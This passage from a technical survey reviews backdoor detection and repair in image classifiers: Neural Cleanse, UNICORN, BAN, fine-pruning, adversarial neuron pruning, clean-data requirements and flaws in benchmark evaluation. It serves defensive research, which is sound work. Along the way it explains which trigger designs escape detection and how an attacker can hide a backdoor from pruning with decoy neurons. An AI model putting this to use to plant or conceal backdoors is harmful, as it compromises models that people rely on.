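If λ is too low, the mask spreads over the image, and if it is too high, the candidate stops working. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with label y. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) tuned λ and the training settings separately for each of its attacks, but Neural Cleanse still detected only two of them.

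The search runs once per label, so the total time grows with the number of labels. For a face recognition model with 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by running a shortened search for every label, then completing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones.

### Finding the label that stands out

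The search can produce a working trigger for almost any label, even in a clean model. In the tests for *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a backdoor detector for models that match images with text, triggers from Neural Cleanse worked more than 99% of the time on a clean model. A working trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if its mask is much smaller than the masks for other labels.

The anomaly index measures how far one mask size lies from the rest:

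index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

For example, a classifier with ten labels might have masks of sizes 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 92, 97, 101 and 18. The median size is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 1, 3 and 80, and their median is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled deviation of about 7.4. The last label has an index of 80/7.4, or about 10.8, and no other label exceeds 1.7. Medians are useful here because an extreme value barely changes them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last label would be only 2.9 deviations from the center, since its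 small mask inflates the standard deviation.

The 95% figure associated with the threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution and describes a single value, while the defender looks at the most extreme of many. It is easy to misread as the probability of a backdoor, as in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), which describes any model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have one. If the mask sizes of clean ten-label models were normally distributed, about 21% of these models would have at least one label more than two standard deviations below the center. The measured rate of false alarms was lower in *BAN* (2024), where Xu, Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 60 clean classifiers and it flagged none.

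### Too few labels, or too many targets

With two labels, the index cannot distinguish a backdoored classifier from a clean one. If a classifier sorts scans into healthy and diseased and the masks have sizes 18 and 98, the median is 58 and both sizes are 40 away from it. The MAD is therefore also 40, and the index is 40/(1.4826 · 40), or about 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same result, because both are equally far from their median. The rule therefore never flags either label, however small the target label's mask is.

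*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) avoids the problem by judging each label separately. For each clean image of one class, the defender searches for the smallest change that moves it to the other class, applies that change to the other clean images of the same class, and records the share that also switch. A minimal change for one image seldom works on another unless there is a backdoor, in which case the search tends to find something close to the trigger, which works on nearly all the images. The defender flags the class that the images switch to if the average share is above one half. This threshold does not need to change between datasets or when there is a second target label.

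The anomaly index also works less well when many labels are targets. Suppose five of the ten labels in the earlier example were targets with masks of size 18, and the other five had the first five sizes on the list. The median size would drop to 53, and the target labels' index would drop to 0.67. *UMD* (2023) points out that detectors that estimate the MAD from all labels include the backdoored ones in their estimate of what is normal.

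Wang, Yao and colleagues found this limit in their own tests. They could detect backdoors with up to three target labels among the ten digits, and detection became very difficult with more than eight among 43 traffic signs. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports an attack on a ten-class photograph classifier in which every label is a target. The highest anomaly index with the backdoor was 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model.

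### The original results

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers. They built four, for handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two collections of faces, using the poisoning method of Gu and colleagues. The trigger was a white square in the corner covering roughly 1% of the image, and the poisoning rate was 10% to 20%. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were existing models that recognize 2,622 faces. The attackers had designed the triggers for these models, which cover 7% of the image, to strongly activate particular neurons.

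All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had one below 2. The two Trojan models share a clean original, so the test covered only eleven different models, too few for a reliable error rate. Neural Cleanse flagged the right target label every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels in one face model and one other label in Trojan Square. The researchers used the training images for these searches. When they used half of the test images instead (5,000 for digits), the index still separated backdoored from clean models.

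Every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images. To see whether the recovered triggers also resembled the attackers' triggers, Neural Cleanse compared their sizes and the neurons they activated. For each trigger, it took the 1% of neurons in a late layer that mattered most, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set. A result of 1 would mean the two sets were identical.

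Neural Cleanse used unlearning to remove the backdoor. It took 10% of the clean training images (all of them for the smaller face dataset), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more epoch. It then measured the ASR with the attacker's original trigger. Before unlearning, the ASR had been at least 97% in every model.

| Model | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Neuron overlap | ASR after unlearning |
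|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | 0.89 | 0.1% |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 25 | 23 | 0.58 | 6.7% |
| Faces (65 people) | 576 | 171 | 0.78 | 6.1% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 0.12 | 0.0% |

The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, for traffic signs.

### Why one success does not imply another

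Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in Trojan Square and reconstructed a trigger that worked. This trigger was in a different part of the image from the attacker's, was less than a tenth of the size, and activated mostly different neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by pruning, which means switching off the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. After they pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of Trojan Square, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A real defender has only the reconstructed trigger to test with and would have thought the repair was successful.

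Unlearning did work on the two Trojan models, but this is weak evidence for the reconstruction, because one epoch of training on clean images alone reduced their ASR to 10.9% and 0%. On the other four models, the same training left the ASR above 93%, so unlearning there depended on the reconstructed trigger.

Reconstructing and removing triggers can work even when detection fails. In the traffic sign classifier with many target labels, the anomaly index no longer indicated a backdoor, but the search still recovered the correct trigger for each one. When every label was a target, unlearning all the reconstructed triggers reduced the average ASR to 2.8%. A cautious team could therefore reconstruct and unlearn triggers in any model, even if no backdoor has been detected.

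Finding one trigger does not rule out others. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a traffic sign classifier with nine triggers, white squares in different positions that all led to the same label. One run of the method found and removed a single trigger, and it took three rounds to bring the ASR of all nine below 5%. The anomaly index can identify the target label but not how many triggers lead to it.

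### Assumptions about the attack

Neural Cleanse does not require the defender to know the trigger, but it works only if the attacker chose a suitable one. The objective and the outlier rule rely on these assumptions:

- The trigger is small. On traffic signs, squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels (19% of the image) produced masks about as large as those for clean labels. The limit was about 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face model with 1,283 people.
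- The trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) uses a different trigger for each image, which leaves no single small pattern to find. A fixed trigger can also escape if it is faint and covers the whole image, as in *Checkerboard* (2026), where the index was 0.96 and 1.12 on two datasets.
- The trigger works on images of every class. If it works only on some, the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this successfully for one backdoored digit classifier, but it multiplies the cost by the number of labels.
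- Most labels are not targets, and there are enough of them for comparison.
- Patterns close to the trigger also activate the backdoor. Gradient descent reaches the trigger by small steps, so it needs some response along the way. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), backdoored models often respond in this gradual way, which helps explain why the search works.

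Neural Cleanse also requires that only large patches can fool a clean model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the method as a search for the smallest adversarial patch, one that fools a network whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Most image classifiers that researchers have tested seem to meet this requirement, but nothing guarantees it.

### Veldanda and Garg's test

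Veldanda and Garg built backdoored networks that break several of these assumptions and applied Neural Cleanse with unlearning to them. They counted a defense as successful if it brought the ASR below 20%. In six of the nine cases, they gave Neural Cleanse the target label, so these results measure reconstruction and removal with part of the detection problem already solved.

| Trigger or attack | ASR before | ASR after | Given the target label? |
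|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit becomes the next one | 95.9% | Method failed | No |
| Clean-label poisoning | 100% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Post-it note on a traffic sign | 99.8% | 12.4% | No |
| Photo filter over the whole image | 90.1% | 29.0% | No |
| Sunglasses on a face | 100% | 38.1% | Yes |
| Lipstick on a face | 91.5% | 28.4% | Yes |
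| Lipstick, eyebrows or sunglasses, one target | 92.2%, 92.2%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 8.7% | Yes |
| Lipstick, eyebrows or sunglasses, three targets | 91.5%, 91.4%, 100% | 30.8%, 0%, 95.7% | Yes |

Without help, the method succeeded only against the Post-it note, a small patch with a single target label that fits its assumptions well. For the sunglasses, the reconstructed triggers had the wrong size, shape and color, but unlearning them still reduced the ASR by more than half. The method barely weakened the backdoor that needs both a triangle and a square, even when given the target label.

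Clean accuracy after unlearning was at least 93% in seven of the eight cases with a result. The exception was the combined triangle and square, where accuracy was only 87.7% before unlearning. A team that checked only accuracy would therefore have missed that several of these repairs had failed.

### What UNICORN and BAN change

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, drop the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. An attacker may instead warp the image slightly or apply a photo filter, which changes different pixels in different images. UNICORN first converts the image into another representation, applies a mask and pattern there, and converts the result back:

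x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t).

Here φ is the conversion, φ⁻¹ reverses it, and t is the pattern. The defender does not know the right conversion, so two extra neural networks learn φ and φ⁻¹ during the search. Because this gives the search a lot of freedom, Wang, Mei and colleagues restrict it in several ways. The mask may cover about 10% of the converted image, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The trigger must also control the prediction through a small part of the network's internal features, whatever the remaining features contain.

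UNICORN still needs white-box access, clean images (ten per class in the main tests) and a separate search for each label. It also assumes a small mask, though in the converted image. It flags a model if the reconstructed trigger for any label works on more than 90% of images. Because this test does not compare labels, it avoids the two-label problem with the anomaly index.

Wang, Mei and colleagues tested detection on 20 clean models and 20 backdoored ones per attack. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the models with a patch trigger, two of those with a photo-filter trigger and eight of those with a warping trigger. UNICORN detected 19, 20 and 18, respectively. Each method wrongly flagged one clean model. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

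Xu and colleagues had less success with it. With its default settings, UNICORN found a working trigger in every model they tried, including clean ones. They adjusted the settings and compared it with Neural Cleanse and their own method, BAN, on CIFAR-10 classifiers of three designs. Adding up their results gives these numbers of flagged models out of 60:

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BAN |
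|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Small patch | 56 | 49 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping | 34 | 55 | 59 |
| Different for each image | 0 | 44 | 59 |
| Reduced color depth | 9 | 40 | 58 |

UNICORN detected many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but it also flagged a third of the clean models. A more flexible search can also find triggers that fool more clean models, and the 90% rule has no baseline to compare the result with. Neural Cleanse did better on the simple patch, the kind of trigger it was designed for.

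BAN changes the network's weights instead of searching for an input trigger. It changes each weight by up to 30% on CIFAR-10, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. The errors spread over many labels in a clean model but tend to collect at the target label in a backdoored one, because the changes activate the neurons that carry the backdoor. This effect varies from run to run, so BAN also learns a mask that separates the features in the network's last internal layer that are needed for correct answers from those that aren't. It then classifies the images using only the features that aren't needed and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label.

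BAN makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape, and it does not search label by label. It took about 56 seconds on one model. BAN can identify a target label but gives the defender no trigger to inspect or use in a filter. It still requires white-box access and clean images, amounting to 1% of the training set for detection and 5% for removal, or 500 and 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues list a detector that needs no clean images as a goal for future work.

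To remove a backdoor, BAN trains the network to answer correctly on clean images even with the harmful weight changes in place. Across five attacks, this reduced the average ASR from 99.3% to 2.2% and clean accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. Across three other attacks, in which every label is a target, it reduced the average ASR from 89.1% to 1.2%.

These figures describe the attacker's original trigger, and other inputs may still activate the same backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested models repaired by several methods, including BAN. Even when the original trigger worked no better than chance, they found alternative triggers with an ASR above 90%. They computed these separately for each image, using the model's weights. Similar small changes can fool clean networks too, so a high ASR alone would not show that the backdoor had survived.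 They therefore examined the network's internal features and found that the new triggers can shift them in the same direction as the old one. An attacker without the repaired weights would find it harder to compute such triggers.

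## Repairing a model with clean data: fine-pruning and what it costs

A team that wants to keep a suspect model can try to repair it without looking for a trigger or a target label. The team needs the model's weights, some clean images and enough computing power to train the model a little further. Two widely used repair methods are fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning. Both can remove a backdoor, but they can also damage a model that never had one.

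### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, consider a client who outsources training and keeps back a validation set that the training service never sees. They build on an observation by Gu and colleagues that triggered inputs activate neurons which stay dormant on ordinary inputs. The defense removes those neurons first:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in its last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that look for local patterns.
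2. Switch off the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, which was 4% in the pruning experiments.
5. Fine-tune the pruned network on the clean images.

The first step needs only images, but the third and fifth also need correct labels. The fourth needs a stopping rule. The defender cannot measure the ASR without the trigger, so the rule has to rely on clean accuracy. In the experiments, the ASR collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point, so a rule based on it happened to stop late enough.

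Liu and colleagues tested a face recognizer with sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recognizer with a noise pattern, and a traffic sign detector with a Post-it note. The table gives the attack success rate after each treatment. The attacker in the traffic sign case wants any wrong answer, so that row gives the share of the detector's normal accuracy that is lost when the trigger is present.

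| Model | No defense | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone often fails because it changes a neuron only if some training image activates it. Clean images leave the backdoor neurons dormant, so their weights stay as the attacker set them.

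Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and trains what is left on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the normal task. The attacker then puts the dormant neurons back as decoys. Pruning a face recognizer built this way lowered the ASR only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. Fine-tuning works here because clean images now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning left an ASR of 0% for faces and spoken digits and 36.6% for traffic signs.

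Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and it made the traffic sign detector more accurate. However, Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that it removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and they could not rule out that some choices would lead it to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Fine-pruning assumes that backdoor neurons barely activate on clean images. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead look for neurons that are easily disturbed. They scale each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited amount, choosing the most harmful changes, as BAN does. Under the same limit, a backdoored network makes more errors than a clean one, mostly by predicting the target label.

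Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and looks for the masks that minimize

α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b).

L is the average classification loss on the clean images, and w and b are the network's weights and biases. The disturbances δ and ξ can be at most ε in size, and "max" means that they take their most harmful values. The first term rewards masks that keep the network accurate. The second rewards masks that keep it accurate under disturbance, which pushes the masks of easily disturbed neurons toward 0. The number α sets the balance between the two. The procedure is as follows:

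1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of labeled clean images and use one gradient step to find harmful disturbances.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the total above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
5. Switch off every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leave the others as they were.

ANP needs labels throughout but does no fine-tuning. It learns one value per neuron instead of adjusting every weight, and the network in the main experiments has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights. Wu and Wang expect ANP to work with very few images because it has far fewer values to learn.

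Its stopping rule is a fixed threshold of 0.2. Wu and Wang found that thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 gave high accuracy and a low ASR in all four network designs they tried. They could check this because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A defender who cannot check can use their threshold, or plant a known backdoor in a test model and choose the settings there. Wu and Wang recommend planting a test backdoor to choose α. Neither approach uses the real attacker's trigger, but both assume that the real backdoor resembles the ones used to choose the settings. The settings also depend on the network design. On a small network meant for phones, the search did not converge with the usual ε of 0.4, so Wu and Wang had to lower ε to 0.2.

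### How many clean images

Papers usually give the amount of clean data as a percentage of the training set. For CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, 5% is 2,500 and 10% is 5,000. Collecting 500 trustworthy, labeled images takes little work for ten everyday classes, but could take a lot for rare diseases.

Wu and Wang compared the two methods on six attacks that had an average ASR of 97.6% before any defense. Averaging their results over the six gives these figures:

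| Clean images | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost | Fine-pruning: ASR left | ANP: accuracy lost | ANP: ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 7.2 points | 2.2% | 0.5 points | 1.9% |
| 500 (1%) | 2.0 points | 21.3% | 1.5 points | 1.2% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 3.6 points | 34.2% | 6.5 points | 2.1% |

With less data, fine-pruning stops removing backdoors reliably. ANP still removes them with only 50 images, five per class, but the repaired model is less accurate. A team can notice the lost accuracy with a few more test images, but it has no way of noticing that a backdoor is still there.

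Fine-pruning's effect also varies widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With 500 images, it reduced the ASR of the patch trigger to 5.3%, but a random pattern blended faintly into the whole image still worked 65.4% of the time.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tests a wider range of clean-data amounts and measures how much accuracy a model with no backdoor loses when it is repaired. It separately counts the backdoored models that end with an attack success rate of 5% or less. Its version of fine-pruning removes 30% of the units in most convolutional layers, rather than only the last.

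| Clean images | Fine-pruning: cost to a clean model | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: cost to a clean model | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 2.17 points | 9 of 9 | 0.97 points | 1 of 10 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 1.72 points | 9 of 9 | 1.06 points | 1 of 10 |
| 50,000 (100%) | 0.28 points | 9 of 9 | −0.08 points | 10 of 10 |

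The same method on the same kind of model can therefore lower accuracy by almost four points or barely change it. The last row is mainly useful as an end point, since a team with 50,000 clean images could train its own model. Fine-tuning with 500 images lowered accuracy only slightly, but it left every backdoor in place.

Fine-pruning lost more accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500 in the first table, but less in the second. Wu and Wang suggest that a network can easily fit a small set of images and so keeps more of its original accuracy. The amount of retraining also differs. Wu and Wang's 2,000 training steps amount to about 500 passes over 500 images, while Xu, Xu and Zhu made ten passes whatever the size of the set. The percentage of clean data therefore doesn't by itself determine how much accuracy is lost. Xu, Xu and Zhu also point out that the original fine-pruning paper never gives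 the size of its clean set, so its 0.2-point figure can't be placed in either table.

### Whether the images are clean, and where they come from

Both methods assume that the clean set contains no poison, so a random sample of suspect data, however small, cannot replace trusted data. If a team draws 2,500 CIFAR-10 images at random from a training set in which 5% are poisoned, about 125 of its "clean" images will carry the trigger and the attacker's label. In fine-pruning, these images activate the backdoor neurons, which then no longer look dormant when the team ranks neurons for removal. Fine-tuning on the same images reinforces the backdoor, and the accuracy check counts the attacker's labels as correct. ANP has a similar problem, because its loss rises if the masks weaken the backdoor.

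A subtler mistake makes a defense look more effective than it is. Xu, Xu and Zhu found that their own code used the same random draw to choose which images to poison and which to give the defender. The defender was therefore repairing the model with the same images the attacker had altered, but without the trigger and with correct labels. No real defender could have known which images to collect. When the researchers made the two draws independent and repeated the experiments, successful removals fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For a version of fine-pruning that treats only the last convolutional layer, they fell from 18 of 32 to none.

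Liu and colleagues also assume that the defender's validation images come from the same distribution as the training data, and Wu and Wang set aside a tenth of CIFAR-10's own training images for the defender. These results therefore describe a defender whose clean images could have been part of the original training set. A client who supplied the training data would have such images, but a person who downloads a traffic sign classifier may only have photographs taken in another country with another camera.

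Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of American traffic signs, and it survived retraining on clean images of Swedish signs, so retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor. But they were testing transfer to a new task, not a repair method, so the result doesn't show how well fine-pruning would have worked with the same images. CLP, a pruning method that Xu, Xu and Zhu include among their defenses, avoids this question because it uses only the model's weights and needs no images.

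Some repair methods need more than clean images. According to *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding methods require the trigger, others require the target label, and the least demanding need only the model and a clean set of about 5% of the training data. The paper's standard method needs the target label, which the researchers propose getting from Neural Cleanse. A team that does this also relies on Neural Cleanse's assumptions, including that the trigger is small and that there are enough labels to compare. The paper also describes a version that doesn't need the target label.

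### Extracting a clean set from poisoned data

A team that holds the poisoned training data may be able to make its own clean set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, so the team can check every label in the dataset against CLIP's prediction.

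The method, CGD, gives each training image two scores, both the usual classification loss for its label. The first comes from CLIP, and a high loss suggests that the label is wrong, as with a plane labeled "bird". The second comes from a model trained on the suspect data for five epochs, and a low loss is suspicious, as in Anti-Backdoor Learning. The second score is meant to catch clean-label poison, which has correct labels and so would have a low CLIP loss. CGD discards the 20% of images with the highest CLIP loss and the 20% with the lowest loss from the other model, which leaves about 70% of the data.

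Xu, Yang and colleagues ran fine-pruning and ANP on this subset and compared the results with those from a trusted clean set of 2,500 images. They tested two static triggers, a patch and a blended image, and four dynamic triggers, which change from image to image.

| Method and trigger type | Trusted set: accuracy | Trusted set: ASR | Extracted set: accuracy | Extracted set: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
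| Fine-pruning, static | 92.1% | 21.7% | 93.3% | 18.2% |
| Fine-pruning, dynamic | 92.8% | 30.9% | 94.0% | 25.2% |
| ANP, static | 85.3% | 21.4% | 86.6% | 18.8% |
| ANP, dynamic | 87.2% | 1.1% | 85.7% | 0.6% |

The extracted set did at least as well in nearly every comparison, but it was about 14 times larger, so the experiment does not show that extracted images are as good as an equal number of trusted ones. It still shows that the team can start with suspect data and no clean images and end with a model and a usable clean set. This moves the team into another defender setting and lets it choose from both groups of defenses. The person who downloads a model can't do this because they have no poisoned dataset to sort.

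The team now relies on CLIP instead of trusted images. CGD has its own repair step, which retrains the model on the clean subset and makes it unlearn the most suspicious images. This step reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%. On a dataset of house numbers with ten classes, where CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, one dynamic trigger still had an ASR of 100%. CLIP also comes from outside and may have its own backdoor. When Xu, Yang and colleagues tested CLIP with a patch-trigger backdoor, the repaired model did not pick up the backdoor.

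Other defenses assume the defender has both suspect and clean data from the start. In *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), the defender controls training on a suspect dataset and keeps a small clean set, which can be as little as 1% of the training data. The defender trains one model normally and a second on the first one's predictions with the top class left out. The idea is that the correct class often ranks second when a trigger has pushed the attacker's label to the top. The two models then learn from each other on the clean images.

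### Repairing a model that was never poisoned

Papers on backdoor repair usually report the accuracy of the backdoored model before and after, and treat the difference as the cost of removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning and pruning can change the accuracy of any model, however. Xu, Xu and Zhu separate the two effects with a twin, a model trained with the same settings and random seed but without the poison. They apply the same defense to both models and compute

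- the reported cost: the backdoored model's accuracy before the defense minus its accuracy after;
- the tare: the twin's accuracy before the defense minus its accuracy after;
- the difference: the reported cost minus the tare.

The tare is named after the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the reading on the scale. Most of the experiments use BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defenses with shared settings. Its software does not run without poisoned data, so the twins usually contain ten poisoned images out of 50,000. The researchers accept a twin only if its ASR is below 5%. In a check, using twins with no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

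The next table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger and a 10% poisoning rate. NAD trains the model to match the internal attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy. SAU and I-BAU are adversarial unlearning methods.

| Defense | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
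| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

All eight defenses reduced the accuracy of clean models. Fine-pruning lowered it by about one percentage point but made the backdoored models slightly more accurate, so testing only the backdoored models would have missed the loss.

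Xu, Xu and Zhu warn against reading the last column as the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor. The backdoored models started 2.06 points below their twins, so retraining on clean images had more to restore, and a negative difference may only mean that the poisoned model had more room to improve. Comparing the two models after the defense gives an average gap of 2.42 points for the first seven defenses, while the subtraction gives 0.36. The data are not enough to determine how much of either figure is due to removal, and the researchers print both without correcting the published accuracy drops.

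Anti-Backdoor Learning does so much damage that Xu, Xu and Zhu record it as a failure rather than a drop in accuracy. With almost no poison to isolate, the method unlearns ordinary images. This ruined 41 of 50 twins across the attacks they tested, whereas Li, Koren and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.7 points on unpoisoned data. BackdoorBench uses its own configuration of the method, so the damage may depend on settings. A team whose training data may well be clean has reason to check for this damage under its own settings before relying on the method.

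Neural Cleanse is unusual because it repairs a model only after detecting a backdoor. In a separate set of 14 backdoored models, it detected and removed every backdoor, lowering accuracy by 0.78 points. It also raised false alarms on four of the 14 clean twins, and repairing those four lowered their accuracy by about three points each. When the researchers forced the repair on all the twins, the average loss was 3.40 points. They attribute this to the large, diffuse pattern found in a clean model, which does more harm to unlearn than a small, real trigger. Unlearning reconstructed triggers in every model as a precaution therefore reduces accuracy most in the models that did not need repair.

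These experiments cover small images and convolutional networks, and nearly all of them use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Xu, Xu and Zhu also ran an exploratory test on language models, but they base no claims on it. In that test, the repair lowered a clean model's performance by 7.5 to 14.4 points, with no trend as the amount of clean data changed.

### When a repair seems to improve the model

Some papers report that a defense removes the backdoor and raises clean accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu traced several such gains to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls the size of training steps and is usually lowered late in training to improve the final accuracy. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, it first drops at epoch 100, when training ends. The attacks' original code used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark shortened the runs without changing it.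 These three attacks use the warping, color-depth and per-image triggers on which Neural Cleanse did worst in the BAN comparison.

The affected models start out less accurate, and any defense that includes further training completes their training. To test this explanation, Xu, Xu and Zhu swapped only the training schedules of two attacks. The table gives the average tare of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

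| Attack | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Warping trigger (WaNet) | −1.84 points | 0.78 points |
| Patch trigger (BadNets) | −2.08 points | 0.50 points |

A negative tare means the clean model gained accuracy. The sign of the tare followed the schedule in 131 of the 132 combinations of random seed and defense. None of these twins had a backdoor, so the gain can't come from removing one. The benchmark's overall rating hides the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero.

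CGD is among the affected methods. Xu, Yang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 3.4 points on models with the warping trigger. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran the released code on clean twins, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the original schedule and fell by 0.41 with the corrected one. The schedule does not explain CGD's low ASR.

To find out how far the error had spread, one of the researchers read 48 papers that propose defenses and cite the benchmark. Two of them, including the CGD paper, claimed that a defense worked without reducing clean accuracy, and that claim clearly depended on the affected models. Nobody else checked the papers independently, so this count is less reliable than the experiments. The error does not change how defenses rank against a single attack, because they all start from the same model.

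### The threshold in the benchmark's version of ANP

BackdoorBench tries many thresholds for ANP instead of using ANP's fixed threshold of 0.2. It discards those that reduce accuracy by 10% or more of its original value and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on triggered test images. A real defender could not do this, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger, and a team that had the trigger could simply train the model to ignore it.

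Xu, Xu and Zhu replaced this rule with one a defender could follow, which is to prune as much as the same accuracy limit allows. The average accuracy loss in clean models rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points for the patch trigger and from 1.78 to 6.79 for the warping trigger. They had predicted that the two rules would differ by at most one point for the patch trigger.

The hidden information mattered mostly on clean models. On backdoored models, both rules led to the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs and removed the patch backdoor equally often. On the clean twins, they agreed in only 35 of 110. A clean model's ASR is below 1% before pruning, so the benchmark's rule picks whichever threshold happens to give the lowest of several tiny numbers, and often prunes very little. The defender can't see the ASR and prunes up to the limit. ANP's published removal results may therefore be more reliable than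 the appearance that it does little damage to models.

The 6.44 figure depends on the accuracy limit, which allows a loss of about nine points. With a stricter limit, ANP reduces accuracy less but is also less effective. In their own setup, Xu, Xu and Zhu allowed a loss of two points on the defender's clean images. ANP then reduced accuracy by 2.0 points but removed only three of 14 backdoors. When they pruned a fixed 20% of the neurons instead, it removed five of eight backdoors, reduced accuracy by 7.7 points, and ruined two of the eight models. Xu, Yang and colleagues used BackdoorBench's code where it was available, so their ANP results probably contain the same hidden information.

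### Choosing a repair without knowing whether there is a backdoor

The reported cost applies to a model that certainly has a backdoor, and most defenders are not in that position. If p is the probability of a backdoor, the expected cost of a repair is

(1 − p) · tare + p · reported cost.

For the patch trigger, fine-pruning has the lower reported cost and fine-tuning has the lower tare. At a 5% chance of a backdoor, the expected loss is about 0.17 points for fine-tuning and 0.99 for fine-pruning. Fine-pruning has the lower expected loss only when the chance of a backdoor is above roughly 43%. Xu, Xu and Zhu found four pairs of defenses whose order changes in this way for the patch trigger, but none of the changes had statistical support for the two other attacks they checked.

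The calculation also does not account for whether the repair works. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning removed the patch backdoor from every model. Against four other triggers, including the blended image, they reduced the ASR to 5% or less in only one of 69 attempts.

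## Query access only: auditing a model and filtering its inputs

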